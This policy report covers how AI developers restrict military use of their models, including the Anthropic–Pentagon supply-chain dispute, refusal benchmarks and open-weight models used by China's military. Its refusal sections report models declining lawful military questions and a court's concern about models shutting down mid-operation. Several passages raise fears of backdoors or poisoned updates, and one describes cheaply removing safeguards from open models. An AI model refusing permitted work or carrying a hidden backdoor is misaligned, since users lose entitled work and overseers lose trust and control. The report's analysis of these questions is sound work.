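OpenAI's old ban was fairly clear. The new rule clearly allows an analyst to use the model to translate a broadcast or summarise reports, but it is less clear whether it allows targeting support. An analyst who helps find a target contributes to harming someone, but is not developing a weapon and may be several steps away from using one.

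Meta's ban named espionage, so it covered intelligence work. But people run Llama on their own machines, where Meta cannot see or stop what they do. The exception to the ban therefore mattered mainly to contractors that wanted to comply with the licence. Scale AI announced Defense Llama, its version for national security staff, on the day Meta made the exception public, so it must have started the work earlier.

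Google's pledge covered technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It might not have covered software that analyzes drone video, even though Project Maven, which used such software, had prompted the pledge. Google withdrew the pledge five months before signing its prototype agreement with the Pentagon, and OpenAI signed its own agreement a month before Google did. When they signed, neither company had a published rule that would have kept its models out of ordinary intelligence work.

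### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-known case of a supplier enforcing its rules against a military customer mostly concerned cloud storage. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, writes that the recordings covered millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft president Brad Smith announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

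The rule was clear enough, but Microsoft had trouble detecting the violation because it does not read the files its customers store. Smith said the review had relied on the company's own business records. An earlier review, which Microsoft described in May 2025, had found no evidence that Israel's military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Journalists had to alert Microsoft to the call recordings. It could then cut off the services because they ran in its own data centres.

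The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and that it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Storage is easy to rent elsewhere, so Microsoft's decision probably caused the unit some expense but little delay. A unit that had built its workflows around one company's language model would have had more to rebuild.

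Microsoft also took less risk than a company that refuses its own government. Israel could take its business elsewhere but had few ways to punish an American supplier, while the US government had several ways to punish Anthropic.

### What Anthropic prohibited and what it could enforce

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of Anthropic's policy. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. The Pentagon's usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

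Neither limit covered reading satellite images of another country, translating foreign intercepts or suggesting targets for a person to approve. The limit on autonomous warfare applied when software took over the decision to attack, and nothing in the court's account suggests that Anthropic required a minimum amount of human review. An officer with 45 seconds to accept or reject a target would still have been making the decision. The intelligence staff who used Claude in Maven could therefore do most of their work without either limit applying.

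Anthropic cannot check whether its customers follow the rules. It delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor and cannot read the prompts. Claude Gov includes software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the US military had used the company's tools in the strike on the school at Minab, he did not know.

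Anthropic also cannot change or shut down a model that is already running on Pentagon systems. It could withhold the next version, but the military would keep the old one and might not fall far behind for months. Anthropic did not try to withhold it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and wrote that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

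Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports, included in the court record, that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns with Palantir, a contractor, about the use of Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took this as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Lin noted that the government's records did not show what the executive had been worried about, and that Michael had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop the operation.

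Only one of the four conditions, the lack of a substitute, clearly favoured Anthropic. Claude was the only model from the four companies used in the Pentagon's classified work at the time, and moving most of that work to other suppliers took just over six months.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Amodei and Michael exchanged draft wording by email from December 2025 to March 2026. During those talks, Hegseth's January strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts.

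On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers that would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If the company refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

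The two threats are hard to reconcile. Labeling a product a supply-chain risk means it is too dangerous for the military to use, but invoking the Defense Production Act would have implied that Claude was too important to lose. Lin later treated this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then imposed the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even outside defence work. The company was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. An American supplier that did want to cut off the military during a war would have to expect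 similar threats.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract, but they did not agree on one.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and each required a separate court case. Anthropic filed both on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
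|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Anthropic won an early ruling in California on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 8 April, the Washington court declined to suspend the other designation. The judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Claude's removal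 therefore went ahead while both cases continued.

In August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole security case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Michael had warned of hidden backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during combat. The government later dropped the claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings users cannot inspect. It argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

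Lin was not persuaded, partly because the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. Khlaaf and colleagues warned that testing might miss behaviour a developer had hidden on purpose, but that is true of every supplier's model. The government also seemed willing to trust Anthropic with other sensitive work. Lin's order cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

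The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require bad intent. The industry association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), quotes the test as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control, which includes training a model to behave in a certain way. Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not help its case, because the Pentagon would need new versions of the model and Anthropic would shape each one.

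The judges also disagreed with Lin about the government's motive. They found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. That concern applies more to restrictions trained into a model than to the two disputed limits, which Anthropic could not enforce once Claude was installed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the judges noted trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested.

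Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she concluded that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive acts, which an openly stated contract limit is not. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, called the decision a "troubling precedent" for contractors.

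Henderson's warning is credible because all the leading developers train restrictions into their models. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could call almost any of these developers a supply-chain risk once it objected to one of those restrictions. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue in 2026 by several billion dollars. The risk of such losses now gives companies a strong reason to drop limits they might otherwise enforce.

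The two decisions can coexist. Lin's decision blocks the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, and its own decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of the department's information systems, including those that contractors work on.

Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the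 executive in three major cases since 2018. Since Maven's users no longer have Claude, a victory would matter more to the next supplier than to them.

### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. But an OpenAI spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions". That is one more limit than Anthropic had insisted on. The Pentagon agreed to this within hours of banning Anthropic, so their dispute cannot have been only about which uses were restricted.

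The more important difference was probably who decides what the limits mean. Michael argued that no extra restriction was needed because law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Most other suppliers went along with this, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. If OpenAI's limits prohibit only what existing law prohibits, the Pentagon gave up nothing by signing them. In an internal memo of 27 February, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken over Anthropic's business, and the public cannot check his claim because the government blacked out the contract's entire oversight section.

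OpenAI is better placed than Anthropic was to notice a violation and act on it, because its engineers work alongside military staff and it could presumably stop a service it operates. But the Pentagon now has agreements for classified networks with eight companies, so it could replace OpenAI's models more easily than it replaced Claude. The appeals ruling also gives OpenAI a reason not to act on a violation.

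A strike is a high-stakes decision, so whether OpenAI's third limit restricts targeting support depends on the word "automated". The limit would probably prohibit software that attacks without human approval and allow software that ranks targets for an officer. The public wording does not address cases in between, such as an officer who approves nearly everything the software suggests.

### Who should set the limits

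In an interview that Toh and Mullins quote, Michael argued that no single private company should control the US military's rules and policies. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. This is also a practical problem, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to consider a request.

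These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but not to punish the company. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs. Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. The majority in Washington thought a complete break was justified because checking each contractor's use of Claude separately would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

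Anthropic presented its limits partly as product safety advice. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the limits came from knowledge of how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic did not think Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Manufacturers routinely tell armed forces what their equipment cannot safely do, and a developer may know about faults that a customer has not found. In tests, imagery models lose much of their accuracy in new surroundings, which is another reason for caution.

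Claude is no more reliable when a person is in charge. If its errors make it unfit to attack by itself, they also matter when it helps choose targets, which Anthropic allowed. The argument for treating the two uses differently is that a person may catch the mistakes. That depends on how much time and independent information the person has, and Anthropic could see neither.

The argument for the surveillance limit is more political. Amodei wrote that AI changes how Americans can be watched "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more information about people than its user intended. Anthropic also said that giving up its limits would contradict its deeply held values. A company is entitled to refuse work on those grounds, but its technical knowledge gives it no special authority over how much surveillance a country should permit, which is normally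 for legislators to decide.

### Contracts as a substitute for law

Other critics think company limits do too little. Just Security argues that the phrase "mass domestic surveillance" leaves out much of what worries people, because the US government does not count buying information as such surveillance. In 2020, Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. The Supreme Court requires a warrant when the government compels a phone company to hand over location records, but agencies maintain that they can buy similar data without one.

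Language models make purchased data more useful. Older software linked databases through shared details such as a name or telephone number. A language model can sometimes identify a person from the content and style of their writing, and can infer political views from text that doesn't state them. A contract that bans mass surveillance without mentioning purchased data could therefore permit an analyst to build profiles of thousands of Americans. OpenAI published new wording on surveillance within days of announcing its agreement, which suggests that a clear limit is hard to write quickly.

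Irion objects that the limits protect only Americans. Even Anthropic's limits covered only surveillance inside the United States. US law places few restrictions on intercepting foreigners' communications abroad, and military analysts work mainly on foreign intelligence, so an "all lawful purposes" clause lets them use a model for nearly all of their work. Irion wants binding international rules, but the United States has not joined any enforceable agreement of this kind, and most international agreements exempt national security.

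A law would have an advantage over a contract because it could bind every supplier and the military itself. A military that loses access to one company's model over a contract limit can switch to another company's, but switching would not get it around a legal ban. Inspectors with security clearances could also examine classified uses that a developer never sees. But passing a law takes much longer than signing a contract, and there has been little progress. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies buying sensitive data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up.

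The president can tighten or loosen the government's internal rules much faster. On 5 June 2026 Trump cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. Its replacement requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law but does not explain how they should do so.

Irion expects contractual safeguards to be ineffective against mass surveillance and thinks only restrictions built into the models would reliably deter it. But Irion doubts that companies will add these restrictions, because doing so would be bad for business.

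## Refusals trained into the models

A model trained to decline certain requests does so immediately, even on an isolated network where its developer can't see them. A contract limit works only if the supplier notices a violation and acts on it, so trained refusals are harder to evade than a usage policy. But they also block lawful work that the developer never meant to prevent.

### Why civilian models decline military questions

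After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on examples of requests it should decline, and often reward it for declining similar ones. The model learns a general pattern, so it may also decline harmless requests that resemble the examples. A bomb-disposal officer and a bomb-maker can ask about a roadside bomb in the same words, and the model usually cannot tell which of them is asking. Declining both may be sensible in a product for the public, but such questions are part of a military analyst's normal work. According to The Intercept, the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

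A model can fail to answer in several ways, each with a different remedy. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it cites safety or policy as the reason for not answering. Removing refusals usually requires changing the model itself. A deflection is a vague, general answer or a change of subject. Deflections may do more harm than refusals, because an analyst can mistake a vague answer for the best the model can give.

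The reply may also be that the model lacks the necessary information, which retrieval can often supply. If the reply is blank, a filter outside the model has probably blocked it. A supplier can adjust or remove such a filter without retraining the model.

### A test designed to provoke refusals

FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military language models and so benefits if civilian ones look unsuitable. US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions for the company without help from AI. The questions had to be realistic and common, but also likely to make a model refuse. The company tested 31 public models on them. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of replies.

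| Model | Answered | Deflected | Lacked information | Blank | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 25.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 12.8 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 12.8 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 45.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.3 |
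| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 97.3 |

With 221 questions, differences of a few percentage points could be chance, but the gap between DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.2 is far too large for that. Refusal rates depend on a model's settings as well as its developer. Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often with reasoning switched on, so a team that turns on reasoning to get better analysis should check whether refusals also increase.

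Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score partly reflects an outside filter. If the filter were removed and the model answered the blocked questions as often as the rest, its answer rate would rise from 47% to about 53%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the filter presumably caught the questions the model was most likely to refuse.

The answer rates probably overstate how many replies an analyst could use. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and another model classified only the replies that contained one. Vague or wrong replies without such a phrase therefore counted as answers. Three classifying models agreed at least 98.6% of the time, but the team has not yet measured their accuracy against human labels.

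Military fine-tuning does not necessarily reduce refusals. EdgeRunner 20B, which the company trained on military documents, answered 3.0% of the questions, the same share as the OpenAI model it was built on. Another EdgeRunner model, built on a model from Mistral, answered 64%. The company did not test the original Mistral model, so it is unclear whether the higher rate came from Mistral's training or EdgeRunner's.

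### Why another test found few refusals

Johns and colleagues found very few refusals in ARMOR 2025, the test of military law and ethics on which most models did well. Of the 21 models, 15 refused nothing, and Qwen 3 Next 80B had the highest refusal rate, at 1.7%. Two models appear in both tests.

| | FitzGerald and colleagues | Johns and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 221 | 519 |
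| How they chose them | Likely to provoke a refusal | Reviewed by hand to avoid violence |
| Form of the answer | Written reply | A, B or C |
| DeepSeek R1, % refused | 25.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini, % refused | 94.7 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 Mini refused nearly everything in one test and nothing in the other, so most of the gap must come from differences between the tests. The tests differ most obviously in their questions, but the format probably contributes too, because a multiple-choice answer gives the user much less potentially dangerous detail than a written explanation.

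FitzGerald and colleagues' other results also show how much answer rates depend on the questions. They had three models write variations on the veterans' questions and kept the 1,500 that the same models rated best. All 31 public models answered a larger share of these than of the originals. The answer rate rose from 13% to 47% for GPT-4.1 and from 18% to 69% for Cohere's Command R+. The models that wrote the variations may have made the questions milder.

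Neither test measures how often a model would refuse in a normal working day, which depends on the mix of requests. If 5% of an analyst's requests resembled the veterans' questions and the rest resembled those in ARMOR 2025, GPT-5 Mini would refuse about 4.7% of all requests and DeepSeek R1 about 2.5%. An analyst who made 40 requests a day would get about two refusals from GPT-5 Mini, which would be annoying but manageable.

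Automated work is more vulnerable to refusals, because a refusal at one step can stop the whole workflow. Refusals would probably be concentrated in work on violent subjects, so workflows on terrorism or targeting might fail repeatedly while most others run normally.

Models can also refuse when an officer is trying to follow the rules. Johns and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B declined some questions about when troops may fire their weapons, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent", even though the researchers had tried to remove violent questions. They recorded few refusals, and some of those may have been formatting errors, because they counted any reply that did not correspond to A, B or C as a refusal.

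These tests used the public versions of models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how often newer models refuse or how often the versions supplied to governments do.

### The disputed OpenAI clause

The Pentagon has asked for fewer refusals, although it and OpenAI deny agreeing to contract language that requires this. The Intercept obtained a version of OpenAI's contract that required work on "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Both sides signed a separate document on 6 February 2026 showing that OpenAI agreed that day to a contract version with the same number as the one The Intercept obtained.

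OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon. He said that OpenAI rejected the language, that the Pentagon agreed to remove it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government's handling of the records made this harder to settle. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the disputed version was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct one without giving a date. Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI gave The Intercept the full contract.

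The denials may well be true, but the public cannot check them. Even OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the language, which is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted.

Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. That is possible, but a supplier could also train a model to answer more questions about enemy weapons while still refusing to help design a biological one. The draft does not specify which requests the model should accept or what refusal rate counts as "minimal". The results above show that a refusal rate means little unless both sides agree on the test questions.

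The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many agencies, made a similar demand in a draft contract clause, under which an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains that this would restrict filters and other guardrails that act while the model is running. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that GSA then put off adding the clause to its contracts. A supplier could fairly easily remove a filter to comply, but it could hardly promise that training would never cause the model to refuse.

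### Versions for government customers

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are more proficient in languages and dialects important to national security. The company built them using feedback from government customers and says they went through the same safety testing as its other models. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from its lawsuit against the government, adds that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests involving military operations or threat analysis.

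Anthropic's general-access models follow *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Claude should behave and acknowledges that some specialised models "don't fully fit" it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article published by the California Law Review, reports that Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same document. The article objects that this leaves out the settings where ethical limits matter most.

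The objection is reasonable, especially since Anthropic can't see how the military uses an installed model. But refusals designed for the public are a crude protection in military work, because they can block a question about the rules for using force and may miss an unlawful request phrased in neutral language. A better military version would answer lawful questions about violence but still refuse, for example, to help with mass surveillance. Anthropic has not published refusal rates for Claude Gov, so outsiders can't tell how close it comes to this. The appeals court in Washington noted refusals, which suggests that government users still encounter some.

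Reports about the other suppliers conflict. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models for the Pentagon, while OpenAI would offer the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails. Four days later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that all three companies had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users.

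Axios may have included usage rules, which OpenAI could relax without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* calls the portal's version "custom" but says it has safeguards in both the model and the platform. For classified networks, OpenAI says it will not provide "guardrails off" models or ones without safety training. It keeps control of its filters and can update them. It also criticises other developers for reducing their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies.

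### How much delay refusals cause

When a supplier cooperates, refusals seem to delay the first installation very little. OpenAI began preparing ChatGPT for GenAI.mil in February 2026. In June one of its officials expected a launch in early July, but ChatGPT launched there on 31 August. According to Tucker, such preparation involves one defence agency building a secure environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. If OpenAI kept its standard refusals, as Albergotti reported, it spent little or none of that time changing them. Before the work started, OpenAI had also spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deal.

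No supplier has published how long it takes to train a government version of its model. Anthropic's work for the government began in 2023, but that work also included partnerships and security approvals, so its timeline does not show how long the changes to Claude's refusals took.

A trained refusal that users discover after installation could take weeks or months to fix. Anthropic cannot alter an installed copy of Claude, so it has to make a new version, which the Pentagon then has to test and install. Analysts could keep using the model for other tasks in the meantime. OpenAI can change a filter in its own cloud much faster, but a change made for another reason could block a request that worked the day before.

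If a supplier will not help, the delay depends mainly on whether the force has another model available. If one is already installed, an analyst can put the question to it within seconds, and because models differ widely in what they refuse, it is fairly likely that one of them will answer. Otherwise the force must fully replace the model, as happened with Maven, where the replacement took at most about four and a half months.

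A force can identify most refusal problems before it commits to a model by running several hundred of its own past requests through each candidate. This should take hours or days, and would show which tasks trigger refusals and how often the model gives vague answers instead. The force would have to use a network approved for those requests, or write unclassified equivalents. Translation and routine summaries will probably cause few problems, while requests about terrorism and targeting are likely to cause more.

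With an open-weight model, a force need not wait for the developer, because refusals can be greatly reduced after release.

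## Open-weight models, which need no supplier's consent

Once a developer has published a model's parameters (its weights), a military user can run the model without a contract. The developer cannot see what the user does with it, and nobody can take back a downloaded copy. Training the model to refuse certain requests does little to stop such a user. In a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing. The developer's only remaining restraint is the licence, which has no effect unless someone is willing to enforce it.

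### What the licences allow

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans military uses and espionage, as its *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* did. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2023) wrote a licence that rules out military use "in any way", and later applied it to its V3 model. Other developers chose Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and pass on a model for any purpose. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use this licence, as do many Chinese models.

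| Model | Licence | Rule on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 4 | Meta's own | Prohibited, with an exception for US defence and security agencies and their contractors |
| DeepSeek V3, first release | DeepSeek's own | Prohibited |
| Qwen, many versions | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Mistral, several versions | Apache 2.0 | None |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 and a short usage policy | None beyond obeying the law |

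Licences can differ between versions of the same model. Mistral, for example, has released some models for research only. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, but Legaltech News (2025) said the trained model came under the custom licence that bans military use, probably confusing R1 with V3.

OpenAI's *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss requires only that users comply with all applicable law. It does not ban weapons development, as the company's rules for its online service do. An armed force that considers its work lawful therefore has nothing to negotiate. These terms are close to the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic.

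DeepSeek's licence is much stricter on paper. Its ban on military use also covers modified versions of the model and other models trained on its output, and anyone who passes these on has to include the ban. DeepSeek reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it can't remotely restrict a copy on an isolated network. Disputes fall under Chinese law and go to the courts in Hangzhou, so DeepSeek would have to sue the Chinese military in a Chinese court to enforce the ban against it.

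A developer may not want to enforce a licence that forbids military use, and it is always free to permit what its own licence forbids. *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* quotes a US State Department spokesperson as saying that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, though this is an allegation by a rival government.

### ChatBIT

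In June 2024, researchers from two civilian universities and two institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences, part of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), described ChatBIT, a model they had built on Meta's Llama 13B. They designed it for open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as news and social media. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the intelligence company Recorded Future, says they claimed that the model could also support planning, training and command decisions.

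Reuters reported on ChatBIT that November. The researchers had fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, fewer than half as many examples as Park and colleagues later used for their Korean defence model. Meta said that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised, but it could do little else because the researchers already had the weights.

The licence did not stop a PLA research team from adapting a model into ChatBIT and publishing the result, but this is weak evidence that ChatBIT is a useful intelligence tool. The researchers wrote that current language models hallucinate seriously and are unsuitable for direct use in open-source intelligence, and there is no public evidence that PLA analysts have used ChatBIT.

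### Patents and tenders

Public records since then show much wider interest in open models and a move towards Chinese ones. Most of these records describe what the PLA or its suppliers want to build or buy. The table gives examples.

| Date | Purpose | Models | Type of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Support for every stage of intelligence work | ChatGLM | Patent application |
| October 2024 | Planning the processing of satellite data | Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B | Patent application |
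| October 2024 | Use on a military office network, with local adaptation | GLM | Procurement notice |
| August 2025 | Translation, extracting key facts, answering questions, flight-path analysis and comparing images | DeepSeek | Request for proposals |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek and Qwen | Procurement notice |
| May 2026 | Building software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Request for comments |

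Haver reports the patent applications. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports the August 2025 request. The other notices are from the House committees' report, which IANS describes in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

The first patent application, from a research academy of the state-owned arms maker Norinco, gives the fullest account of how a Chinese defence institute proposes to adapt a general model. The academy starts with ChatGLM, an open-weight family developed by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. It collects data from public sources, human agents, intercepted signals, imagery and maps, and technical studies of weapons, and makes nine datasets from them. It then builds further collections from these datasets. The model retrieves recent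 intelligence from one collection. The academy uses another, which military specialists check, to fine-tune a small share of the model's parameters, as LoRA does. Finally, it writes instruction templates for each task, such as telling the model to act as a strategic analyst and look for hidden patterns.

These are much the same steps that American, Korean and Brazilian teams have used, so Chinese developers do not seem to have an unusual technical shortcut. The difficult part is the data. A patent applicant can propose combining reports from spies with intercepts and satellite images without having any of them. The patent office granted this application in May 2025, but patent examiners do not check whether the resulting model gives good answers. Haver did not test the technical claims either, and warns that organisations developing or selling such tools have reason to exaggerate.

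Tenders are better evidence of demand, because a unit that publishes one intends to spend money, but few can be tied to intelligence work. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry, but only three likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence purposes. These were a service to collect, translate and analyse internet data and write reports; a warning system for infectious diseases; and a set of tools for scientific and technical intelligence. Fifteen more projects were plausible, but the documents contained too little detail to confirm them.

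The first PLA document naming DeepSeek in these records dates from February 2025, the month after the company released R1. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek, with some documents counted more than once. In October, a Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025) identified a dozen PLA tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites dozens of distinct documents found over six months. The PLA's procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in that time, so the documents are a tiny share of the total. Public notices presumably also leave out the most secret purchases, which are the most likely to concern intelligence.

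### Evidence of delivery and use

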